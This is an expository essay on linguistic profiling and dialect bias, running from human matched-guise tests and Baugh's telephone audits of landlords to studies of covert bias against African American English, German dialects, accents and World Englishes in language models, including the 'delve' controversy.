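Both French and English speakers preferred the English guises, according to *Thirty Years After Bill 101* (Kircher, 2014). Kircher attributes this to the city's economy, in which an English-speaking minority held a disproportionate number of the best jobs and French speakers needed English to get ahead. A 1977 law then made French the main language of work and education in Quebec. When researchers repeated the test in 1984, French speakers still rated English higher in status, but they now felt as warmly towards French as towards English.

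Kircher tested another 147 young people in 2007, using a questionnaire as well as recordings. Their answers to direct questions showed that they knew they were supposed to feel attached to French, but their ratings of the voices suggested that they privately preferred English. So the attitude people express when asked about a language can differ from the one they express when they hear it.

### Baugh's telephone calls

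John Baugh, the linguist whose comparison of AAE recordings Labov had relied on, studied people's decisions rather than their opinions. He grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and could speak AAE, Chicano English (which many Mexican Americans speak) and Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most US publishers use. After his own experiences trying to rent an apartment near San Francisco, he began telephoning landlords who advertised in local newspapers.

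*Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) reports how often Baugh got an appointment when he phoned landlords in three dialects. He called each landlord once in each dialect, in random order and at least half an hour apart. Every call began with the same sentence about the apartment advertised in the newspaper, but he gave a different name and return number each time.

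| Area | White residents | Appointments, AAE | Appointments, Chicano English | Appointments, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 32% | 79% | 62% | 58% |
| Oakland | 33% | 72% | 58% | 69% |
| San Francisco | 54% | 64% | 53% | 72% |
| Palo Alto | 85% | 48% | 32% | 63% |
| Woodside | 95% | 29% | 22% | 70% |

In Woodside, Baugh was more than twice as likely to get an appointment with a landlord in SAE as in AAE. In East Palo Alto, AAE did best. The ranking of the three dialects therefore varied by town, but only SAE worked reasonably well everywhere. SAE was anonymous in one practical sense, because its speakers didn't have to consider which town they were calling.

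The useful comparison is between appointment rates for different guises in the same area. The article treats 50% as the rate to expect by chance, but landlords don't grant appointments at random.

American law forbids racial discrimination in housing, but a landlord who has never met a caller can deny having known the caller's race. In a 1991 case, one judge listened to a witness and noticed only a trace of a Brooklyn accent. To find out what listeners can tell from a voice, the researchers played 421 Stanford students a single sentence spoken by Baugh and 20 other people. The students recognized even Baugh's least convincing guise as the one he intended slightly more than 80% of the time.

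Baugh made every call himself and knew what he was testing, so he may have unintentionally been less persuasive in some guises. But telephone audits by the sociologists Douglas Massey and Garvey Lundy a few years later also found that callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, according to *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026).

Baugh named the practice linguistic profiling. It means denying people goods, services or opportunities because of how they sound, usually without seeing them. In *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* (2023), he describes property managers who let every call go to an answering machine and then rang back only the white callers. The others could not know why nobody had replied.

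### A matched-guise test for language models

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted Lambert's test to language models. They paired tweets in AAE with SAE translations. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability the model gave to a trait word coming next.

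The score for a trait word *x* is the average, over *n* pairs of tweets, of the logarithm of a ratio:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log [ *P*(*x* after the AAE tweet) / *P*(*x* after the SAE tweet) ]

A positive score means that the model associates the word more with AAE, and a negative score means that it associates the word more with SAE. With three pairs and invented probabilities, the calculation for "lazy" looks like this:

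| Pair | Probability after AAE | Probability after SAE | Ratio | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Average | | | | 0.37 |

A score of 0.37 means "lazy" was about 1.4 times as probable after AAE. But "lazy" was an unlikely continuation in all six cases, so the score doesn't mean the model would call the speaker lazy.

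Hofmann and colleagues used several prompts and 2,019 pairs of texts, each pair with the same meaning in AAE and SAE. They also compared AAE and SAE tweets that weren't translations of each other, and averaged the two sets of results. They tested twelve versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The trait words came from a series of psychology studies that began at Princeton in 1933, in which people chose the adjectives they thought best described various ethnic groups. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all associated the same five adjectives most strongly with AAE: dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant and lazy. GPT-4's top five were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant, according to an earlier version of the article, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024).

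The researchers call this bias covert because the dialect triggers it without anyone naming a group. They measured overt bias by replacing the tweets with explicit descriptions of people as Black or white. GPT-4's top five words for Black people were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. The gap between covert and overt bias resembles the one Kircher found in Montreal but is much wider.

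Hofmann and colleagues' best-known claim is that the models' covert stereotypes are more negative than any ever recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the Princeton studies asked people openly what they thought of an ethnic group. Many who gave polite answers in 2012 might have given harsher ones in a matched-guise test. The result shows that the models' reactions to AAE resemble what Americans were willing to say in 1933, not that they are worse than what Americans think now.

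For jobs, the average score was −0.046, so a typical occupation was only 4% or 5% less probable after AAE. The differences between occupations matter more. The models associated AAE most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian, and least with psychologist, professor and economist. Among jobs with a known prestige rating, a score 0.1 higher was associated with a rating about 0.8 points lower on a nine-point scale. The scores explained 19% of the variation in prestige. That analysis excluded GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide enough of its probabilities.

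The researchers then asked the models to judge defendants, giving one of the tweets as each defendant's statement. For an unspecified crime, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of AAE texts and 62.1% of SAE texts. In prompts where the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE texts and 22.8% of SAE texts. The difference in death sentences held for every model except T5, where one of the smaller versions caused the exception.

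To isolate the effect of dialect, Hofmann and colleagues gave the models only a tweet, such as one about bad dreams, as evidence for sentencing a murderer. The percentages therefore don't show what would happen in a real case, where a model would also read testimony and forensic reports. That evidence might eliminate the effect of dialect or limit it to close cases. Hofmann and colleagues oppose using AI for such decisions. Baugh's figures are stronger evidence of harm because real landlords turned him away. Hofmann and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to software that analyses job applicants' social media posts, which they say some employers already use.

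A defender of the models could add that they only predict text. If people who write in AAE hold fewer professorships, partly because of discrimination, then a model that expects this is accurate rather than prejudiced. This is a reasonable defense of the predictions about jobs, although an applicant is still harmed if an employer rejects them because of the prediction. It is a poor defense of the words "dirty" and "stupid", since they don't describe who holds which jobs.

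### Dialect or informality?

A more technical objection is that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. The AAE tweet about bad dreams continues with "cus" and "feelin", where the translation has "because" and "feel". Many white Americans also write "cus" to their friends. If a model associates casual spelling with rudeness and careful spelling with intelligence, it will seem biased against AAE even if the grammar doesn't affect its judgments.

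Hofmann and colleagues tested features of African American English one at a time, including "finna" for the immediate future and the "be" that marks habitual actions, and every feature triggered the stereotypes to some degree. They also tested text with random errors and text in Appalachian English, another stigmatised dialect, and found that a general bias against errors or stigmatised dialects didn't explain the results.

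Informality can't easily explain the results from the unpaired tweets, because the SAE examples there were ordinary tweets rather than tidy translations. Subject matter could explain them, since Black and white users may write about different things, but it can't explain the paired results, which agreed with the unpaired ones.

Some of the tweets used as examples of AAE may also have been misclassified. They came from a collection that another team had sorted with the dialect program that proved unreliable on C4's web pages. The program was designed for tweets and should do better on them, and the paired tweets had each been rated 99.9% certain. Still, some of the texts may be poor examples of how anyone speaks.

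Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs, and their results suggest that informality plays some part. They asked Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model that the article calls GPT-4.0-mini to rate the content of each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated tweets one at a time, the largest gaps were for "articulate", "incoherent" and "unsophisticated", and the smallest was for "determined". A reader who was merely fussy about spelling might produce that pattern, but the models also rated the AAE tweets as less intelligent and more aggressive, which fussiness explains less well.

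The best evidence against the objection is *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), which used Wikipedia articles written in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated 350 of them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Both versions were encyclopedia prose, so the difference in formality should have been much smaller than with tweets.

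Bui and colleagues gave the two versions to a model as samples from two writers and asked it to assign adjectives to one writer or the other. In a second task, the model had to make decisions about the writers, such as which should apply to be a psychiatrist and which a farmworker. A score of 1 means every choice fitted the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means every choice went against it. On education, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for adjectives and 0.91 for decisions. A score of 0.91 means the model matched the dialect writer with the less educated option in about 95 of every 100 decisions.

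The nine other models, all open-weight, came from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Aya Expanse and Leo-HessianAI families. They also associated dialect with a lack of education, and nearly all the models reacted more strongly to dialect than to standard German full of random errors. Within each family, the larger model was usually more biased than the smaller one.

People tend to hold a favourable stereotype of German dialect speakers as friendly. When assigning adjectives, the models more often described the dialect writer as unfriendly, but they followed the human stereotype when choosing between a chatty co-worker and a distant one. The stereotype a model shows can therefore depend on how researchers ask.

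The scores near 1 need careful interpretation because the test didn't let the models rate the two writers as equally educated. A slight but consistent preference would produce the same score as a strong one. GPT-5 Mini almost always picked the same writer as less educated, but its score doesn't measure how large a difference in education it inferred.

### Does naming the dialect help?

Hofmann and colleagues found that models treated Black people more favorably when the prompt named their race than when it only showed their dialect. The German study found the reverse. In 70% of the significant comparisons for adjectives and 88% of those for decisions, telling a model that someone writes in Bavarian produced more bias than showing it a Bavarian text.

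However, Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while Bui and colleagues named a way of writing. Developers have worked hard to stop models from insulting Black people, but probably much less hard to stop them from insulting the Bavarian dialect. The two results are compatible if post-training protects only the groups developers thought of.

People also react to labels. Baugh describes an experiment in which listeners heard the same recordings of second-language Mandarin with different surnames attached. When the surname was Uyghur, they judged the speaker to be hardworking but less employable.

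Kondapally and colleagues provide a better comparison because they named AAE itself. Naming the dialect reduced the bias of LLaMA and DeepSeek when the models rated tweets one at a time, but increased the bias of DeepSeek and the OpenAI model when the models saw both tweets together. These results only partly support their claim that, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues, naming the dialect makes the bias worse.

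Presenting the tweets together made a difference even without a label. DeepSeek's gaps between AAE and SAE grew by 52% on average, though other versions of LLaMA didn't consistently show an increase. Kondapally and colleagues point out that presenting them together is closer to hiring, where an employer compares candidates. But two sentences with the same meaning differ only in wording, while real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications, which should make the wording matter less.

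### Can post-training remove it?

Training on human ratings had little effect on covert bias in the older models. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which didn't have such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the five words that each model associated most with Black people on a scale from −2, very unfavourable, to 2, very favourable. When the prompt named race, the average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, the change from −1.15 to −1.03 wasn't significant.

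The article says that this training "exacerbates" the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap widened because the overt stereotypes improved, not because the covert ones got worse. The danger is that a developer who tests only for overt racism will think the problem has gone.

The improvement in overt stereotypes is also reason for some optimism, because it shows that developers can change a model's associations when they try. Raters bring their own reactions to AAE, and Hofmann and colleagues report that common collections of human ratings contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of AAE and SAE alike. Developers could write such examples.

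Kondapally and colleagues tried something similar by training LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. This reduced the gap for half of the traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but increased it for others. When the model rated the two versions side by side, the effects were inconsistent. The article gives conflicting lists of the traits that improved, so the method isn't a proven fix. The experiment was also small and used one small model, so it is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve.

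The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, so its percentages can't be taken to describe current ones. But the German results for GPT-5 Mini show that a much newer model, with much more post-training, could still strongly prefer people who write in standard German.

### Is the prejudice about race or prestige?

AAE is associated with Black speakers and also with low prestige, so a comparison with SAE can't show which association a model is reacting to. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji designed a test to separate the two associations in "From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models", which won a best paper award at the AIES conference in October 2026. The title refers to the biblical story in which soldiers at the Jordan identified their enemies by asking them to say "shibboleth".

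The researchers wrote 260 sets of sentences in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and gave them to ten open-weight models. The models judged each speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour and roommate, to test whether bias changes as the relationship becomes more personal. The researchers measured the probabilities the models assigned to words such as "reliable", "trustworthy", "shady" and "corrupt", and collected more than half a million scores. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

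The two Nigerian varieties make the design more informative than a comparison of AAE and SAE. Both belong mainly to Black speakers, but only one is a national standard. If models mark down only Pidgin, they are probably reacting to prestige. If they also mark down Nigerian Standard English, race or nationality becomes a better explanation. However, educated Nigerian writing can look very much like educated American writing, so a model might treat the two alike only because it can't tell them apart.

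The German study found that models were biased against writers of dialects associated with rural people rather than a racial minority, so dialect bias can occur without a racial association. But the Appalachian comparison suggests that models are not equally biased against all nonstandard varieties.

Orji says that any difference between the four versions "has to come from the dialect and nothing else". That holds only if the sentences match in formality as well as meaning. Abdullah adds that ordinary tests of a model's answers won't catch this bias, because it lies in the probabilities of words and not in the text the model produces. The German and side-by-side studies both found bias in the ratings and recommendations that models gave, which weakens the possible objection that a bias nobody sees in an answer does no harm.

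### Scoring accents

Speech allows a cleaner test than writing, because speakers with different accents can read the same words. In November, *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reported on a University of Washington study of interviews and tests, in which models from Google and OpenAI scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script. An examiner may have good reason to grade pronunciation in a test of spoken English, but a lower score for the same answer is hard to defend in an interview for a bookkeeping job.

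Other studies of models that accept speech have found smaller or different effects. *VIBE* (2026) compared several tasks and found the least accent bias when models reviewed candidates, the task closest to an interview. On recordings of 24 speakers, its measure of bias averaged 1.97 for reviewing candidates and 8.25 for giving advice. An earlier test with a different set of accents produced the same pattern.

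*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) looked at how well models answer people with different accents. One model, LFM2-Audio, was most helpful to Southern British speakers and least helpful to Eastern European speakers. In 238 comparisons, another language model picked the worst of the answers given to six accents. It most often chose the answers to Eastern European speakers (52 times) and Chinese speakers (45 times). Equal treatment would have produced about 40 for each accent, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

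These findings may not conflict, because scoring speakers and answering them are different tasks. A model could give two callers equally good advice and still rate one of them lower in an interview. The studies do show that no single figure can describe accent bias in language models, because the bias varies with the model and the task.

### Where in the process does the bias enter?

Hofmann and colleagues think the models learned their stereotypes from the web pages used in pretraining, which include "mock Ebonics", or parodies of Black speech. Developers then remove much of the open racism through filtering and human ratings, but not contempt for a dialect, because few people recognise it.

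This account is plausible, and the models must have learned the associations from something. But the researchers didn't trace any stereotype to particular documents or train a model without those documents. They note that the bias varied in strength with the training corpus, but models trained on different corpora also differed in design.

T5 and GPT-2 associated AAE with the same five words, including "dirty" and "stupid", although they were trained on different text. T5 was trained on C4, whose list of forbidden words probably removed much genuine AAE and left a good deal of imitation. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models' agreement suggests that the stereotypes are widespread in English text and did not come from a single corpus or filter.

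*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, August 2026) examined how models treat dialect at each stage of their construction. It is mostly about how well models process AAE rather than how they judge its speakers. It used three sets of paired texts: the tweets and their translations, a collection of reasoning problems in SAE and AAE, and sentences that a rule-based program had converted into AAE and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English.

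The first stage is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the units a model reads. A tokenizer may have one token for "building" but need three for "buildin'". Across the tokenizers that Yang tested, AAE tweets needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average. The AAE, Appalachian and Chicano texts generated by rules were also longer than SAE, while the Indian and Singaporean ones were shorter. The Indian and Singaporean results need checking on real writing, since no Indian or Singaporean wrote the sentences.

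Yang then gave nine models the reasoning problems split into single characters, which should have closed the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE if the usual splitting were its only cause. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. This suggests that the gap comes mostly from what the models have learned. But they had learned from text split in the usual way, so the tokenizer could still have contributed during training.

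For pretraining, Yang measured gradients, the adjustments a model would make to its parameters after reading a text. On a scale where 1 means that two adjustments point in the same direction, the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem scored 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for unrelated SAE problems. Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE text had about the same effect as changing it to AAE.

Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE documents, but the measurement doesn't quite show this. The adjustments may differ only because the model has different things to learn from AAE, as it would from any dialect. The SAE problems also came from one benchmark, so they probably shared a style that made their gradients alike.

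A simpler measurement, the penalty for each token (−log *p*), is more convincing. It was on average 0.56 higher for AAE, so the models typically gave the word or fragment that came next only about 57% as much probability as they did in SAE. AAE was harder for the models to predict, as one would expect if their training data contained less of it.

The next stage is the reward model, a program that predicts which answers raters will prefer. Yang gave ten of them the same correct answer to the SAE and AAE versions of each problem. Eight scored the two versions differently, but the direction varied. On average, they scored the SAE version 0.43 higher for algorithm problems and the AAE version 0.14 higher for planning problems. All the differences were small relative to the normal spread of scores.

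Yang also had reward models score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than those found only in SAE, such as "Calculate". This doesn't show much, because "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect. Overall, the results give little support to the idea that reward models simply penalize AAE, but they also give no sign that the models correct for the disadvantages AAE has elsewhere.

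At the last stage, when people use the finished model, accuracy on the reasoning problems was 3.09 percentage points lower in AAE than in SAE. Random errors and translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Yang found a gap between SAE and AAE in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were more likely to continue AAE text in SAE than in AAE.

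Yang says that the tax accumulates at every step, but the evidence shows only that some difference is measurable at every step. Yang trained no models and took the gradients from ones that had already finished pretraining. The paper can't identify when the disparities arose, as Yang acknowledges in discussing its limitations.

Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at predicting AAE but showed stronger covert stereotypes about its speakers, so difficulty with the dialect doesn't explain the prejudice either. Adding more AAE to a corpus might therefore produce a model that handles the dialect better but is just as prejudiced, especially if the new text included more parodies.

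The matched-guise studies are good evidence that models have learned social judgements about language, because the judgements appear in several models, in two languages, and with different kinds of text. To show that a particular corpus caused them, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without the suspect documents and run the test on both. Employers and landlords can check their own software without waiting for that experiment by submitting the same application in two dialects, much as Baugh made the same telephone call in different dialects.

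## The dispute over "delve": whose English AI writing is measured against

Readers can profile a writer by vocabulary as well as by dialect. In spring 2024, many people began to treat "delve" as a sign that ChatGPT had written a text. Nigerians who had used the word since school objected.

The suspicion had a sound basis. At the end of March, people on social media pointed out that "delve" was spreading through scientific papers. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found that in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in early 2024. When they had GPT-3.5 write nearly 10,000 abstracts, it used forms of "delve" about 218 times per million words, compared with fewer than two in PubMed. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications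 through excess vocabulary*, estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

### Paul Graham's post and the replies

On 7 April, the investor Paul Graham wrote on X that he had noticed "delve" in an email he received about a new project. He called the word "a sign that text was written by ChatGPT". The post drew more than 17 million views. Graham also argued that people use certain words only when they are writing and "want to sound clever", according to TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site.

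Many Nigerians replied over the next two days. One called "delve" "normal regular parlance in Nigeria". The writer Elnathan John recalled that teachers had flogged pupils for speaking their own languages at school, and said that Westerners still doubted their knowledge. Another user worried about students abroad, whose professors already suspected them of cheating. But other users told Graham's critics that they preferred the "simplicity of American English". Afrocritik, an African culture magazine, said that until Graham's post, "many of us thought" the signs editors used to detect AI writing were "a uniform metric".

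AI companies hire African workers to write and rate example answers, and on 16 April Alex Hern argued in the Guardian that these workers had produced a system that "writes slightly like an African". He said that "delve" was much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. He called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, an essay from December 2025, reported that some people had come to accept Hern's explanation, and itself described words like "delve" as not unusual in Nigerian English.

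In *Delving Into Reader's Digest*, the Nigerian writer Túbọ̀sún guessed that many of his generation had picked up "delve" from the magazine Reader's Digest, which ran a column called "It Pays to Increase Your Word Power". He partly agreed with Graham about sounding clever, admitting that Nigeria has a "famous predilection for ostentatious language". But he pointed out that language models learn from magazines and novels too. If so, Nigerians and ChatGPT could share a vocabulary without any annotator having passed it on.

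### Who uses "delve" most?

*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) checks the claim about Nigeria in a corpus of online news from many countries. From 2018 to 2022, "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words. The rate rose to 4.68 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was 4.38 in 2024. The highest rates came from Asian countries and territories, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, not from Nigeria or Ghana.

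This leaves Hern's claim without support but doesn't disprove it. The corpus contains only news, while Hern was writing about business English, and Ugwuanyi gives no rates for individual countries. Juzek and Ward had also searched the International Corpus of English and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. But most of the national collections in that corpus contain about a million words, so a phrase that occurs 1.5 times per million words would appear only once or twice in each.

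Human ratings might still explain some of the vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a version of Meta's Llama that had learned from human preferences with one that hadn't. The first used "nuanced" 51 times per million words and the second 0.6 times. The researchers then asked 400 people, 90% of them from Africa, to choose between pairs of similar abstracts. Excluding careless responses, the raters chose the abstract with more of the model's favoured words 52.4% of the time. Developers collect so many ratings that even a preference this small could affect a model.

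However, the experiment can't show that the preference is African, because it had no British or American raters for comparison. The researchers had also removed every abstract containing "delve". In their earlier experiment, with 201 people in India, raters preferred the other abstract when one had "delve" in its first sentence. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters anywhere may treat impressive words as a sign of quality.

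Ugwuanyi argues that people attributed "delve" to Nigeria because of what they already thought of Nigerian English. In this case of social indexing, people heard an ornate word, associated ornate English with Nigerians, and wrongly concluded that the word was especially Nigerian. Many Nigerians agreed that the word was theirs, but their defence needed less evidence than Hern's explanation. They only had to show that "delve" is an ordinary word in Nigeria, which can be true even if Malaysians use it more.

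Ugwuanyi is less convincing about Hern's motives. He takes Hern's phrase "the final indignity" to mean that it is undesirable for AI to sound African. But Hern says in his next sentence that African English now sounds like AI, so he was more likely complaining on behalf of people whom readers would mistake for machines.

Graham's mistake was to treat a word that is good evidence of AI writing on average as equally good evidence about everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot uses "delve" in 50 of every 1,000 emails, most people use it in 1, and people who learned much of their English from books use it in 10. If chatbots write half of each group's emails, a reader who rejects every email containing "delve" will be wrong about 1 in 51 of the emails rejected from most people, but 1 in 6 of those rejected from people who learned from books. The same problem arises with any word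 that one group uses more than another. A stereotype makes it worse by leading readers to look for the word in the wrong group.

### Ten varieties of English

The dispute over "delve" was part of a wider argument about World Englishes, the established national and regional varieties of English, such as Nigerian, Indian and Singaporean English. Several studies have measured how models respond to people who write in these varieties.

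For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. Two reviewers counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and in the model's replies. A feature of Kenyan English, for example, is leaving out an article, as in "All I wish you is happy stay".

| Variety of the message | Features in messages | Features in replies | Share retained | American spelling, messages → replies |
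|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% | 47% → 52% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% | 4% → 33% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% | 0% → 36% |
| Nigerian | 44 | 5.5 | 13% | 2% → 45% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% | 4% → 38% |
| Irish | 26 | 1 | 4% | 1% → 27% |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3% | 2% → 11% |
| Scottish | 37 | 1 | 3% | 0% → 26% |
| Singaporean | 40 | 1 | 3% | 1% → 14% |
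| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% | 1% → 23% |

The retention figures exaggerate the difference. The features of Standard American English included ordinary grammar, such as the "-s" in "that helps", which most formal replies would contain regardless of the message. Someone who writes to a stranger in Scottish English also may not expect a reply in it. Spelling is better evidence of an American default, because even Standard British English, the other prestigious standard, was affected. British spelling appeared in 45% of the Standard British messages but only about 5% of the replies.

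Native speakers then rated 879 replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, they rated replies to the other eight 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message. They also rated these replies 10% more respectful, possibly because they associated standard English with respect. Different people rated each variety, so some of these gaps could reflect differences in how the groups used the scales. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also long out of date, so the study describes early chatbots better than current ones.

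### What disappears when a model rewrites a text

In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) examined how chatbots change people's own words when asked to improve their writing. They collected 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, about a third of them American. They listed 108 markers of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English and found 624 uses of them in the texts. Five small open models then rewrote every text to make it "more professional & grammatically correct".

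| Kind of marker | Example of a change | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic: politeness and social position | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 71.5% |
| Syntactic: grammar | "discuss about" → "discuss" | 56.3% |
| Lexical: vocabulary | "do the needful" → "take necessary action" | 37.1% |

Overall, the models removed 53.1% of the markers. The study's headline figure is much lower, at 10.26%. The study seems to have counted texts without any markers as having lost none, although it says it excluded those texts.

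The user asked for some of these changes. A human editor would probably change "discuss about" too, but the researchers didn't compare the models with human editors. The changes to forms of address are more worrying. A junior employee who writes "Respected sir" has chosen a degree of deference, and replacing it with "Hello" changes how the employee treats the boss without changing the request.

Asking the models to preserve "cultural voice & regional expressions" reduced the average loss by 29%. If that proportion applies to the markers in the table, more than a third would still disappear. The researchers say that models can keep markers without losing meaning, and across individual texts, marker loss and meaning preservation were largely unrelated. But the five models ranked in exactly opposite orders on the two measures. Mistral-7B removed the most markers and stayed closest to the original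 meaning, while Qwen3-8B removed the fewest and drifted furthest. A model can keep "kindly" and still change the meaning of the rest of the email. No speakers of these varieties judged the results, so the study doesn't show which losses they would mind.

Models can remove subtler traces of a writer's background too. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a classifier guessed the native languages of the people who wrote older research abstracts. Its score, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.73 to 0.37 after Google's Gemma rewrote the abstracts, and to 0.46 after GPT-4o did. The classifier seems to have mistaken more of the texts for American English after the rewriting.

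### Do models correct African American English?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how six models predict the next words, using 17,479 tweets in AAE and translations of them. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". The tendency to favor Standard American English was strongest in sentences with negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", which schools have long taught pupils to avoid.

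The models chose between continuations and did not edit anyone's sentences, so "correct" is too strong a word. Their preference also depended on how the researchers measured it. All six models assigned higher probability to SAE, but when the researchers asked them to pick the better continuation, Phi-4 chose SAE 59.9% of the time, Gemma 3 chose AAE 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 was close to even. A model that assigns higher probability to standard English is likely to drift towards it when extending or editing a user's text, but that would need separate testing.

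### The trouble with imitating a dialect

Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2026) argue in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* that AI systems make standard English, especially the American kind, look like the normal and legitimate way to write. People who get worse answers in their own variety then have a reason to switch to the standard, which makes it look even more normal. An obvious remedy is for models to answer people in their own variety, but they warn that a model's imitation may caricature the variety's speakers.

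Fleisig and colleagues had seen this happen when they told GPT-3.5 to match the style of a message. Raters found the replies 9% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding. They found that GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's but were 18% more stereotyping. The rise was 39% for the two standard varieties and 14% for the other eight, so GPT-4 exaggerated standard and non-standard English alike. One Singaporean called its "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy, while a Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was responding "like people like me". Ugwuanyi describes a similar test in which the linguist Maria Kuteeva asked ChatGPT to put an academic abstract into Nigerian English. The result drew heavily on Nigerian Pidgin, which few Nigerian academics would use in an abstract.

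Better imitation could solve this part of the problem. The AAE study tried a method called activation steering. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal states when it read AAE and when it read SAE, then added some of that difference while the model was writing. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of steered and ordinary continuations without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the ordinary version in 9.8%. They called the steered text exaggerated 5.1% of the time and the ordinary text 35.2%. The speakers belonged to the research team, so outsiders should repeat the test, but it suggests that a model can imitate the dialect without caricaturing it.

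Smith and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even if a model imitates AAE accurately. Outsiders could use a convincing imitation to pose as members of a community, as Russian accounts spreading misinformation have posed as Black Americans. Companies could also profit from a way of speaking without giving anything to the people who created it. Yet if a model refuses to write in AAE, it denies AAE speakers writing in their own variety of English, which SAE speakers receive automatically.

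Smith and colleagues conclude that no single behaviour is correct, and that the important question is who has the authority to decide. This is fair, but they find fault with every default, and a developer still has to choose one. One reasonable approach is to let users decide. The AAE study cites research in which Black users found corrections of their dialect hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used the dialect.

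### Will AI make English more uniform or more varied?

The linguist Christian Mair has proposed that AI may make English both more uniform and more varied, a possibility he calls the "standardisation paradox". As Ugwuanyi explains it, developers and users make the language more uniform by favouring standard English. But models also learn from forum posts, video transcripts and the work of annotators in many countries, so they could spread features of other Englishes to new readers.

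So far there is much more evidence for uniformity than for diversity. The spelling counts, the rewritten emails and the research abstracts all show text moving towards an American standard. The best-known example of a variety spreading through AI was "delve", and the evidence that it came from Africa is weak. Ugwuanyi himself warns that a feature can enter a model's training without anyone treating it as legitimate. A model that has learned Nigerian English from its corpus can write it, but people won't read more varied English if the model almost always answers in American English.

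### The case for a standard default

The best reason for a common standard is that people from different places can understand it. An Indian manager who writes "prepone the meeting" wants it moved earlier, but a colleague in Texas may not know the word. A chatbot usually can't tell who will read a text, so the form most readers know is a sensible default.

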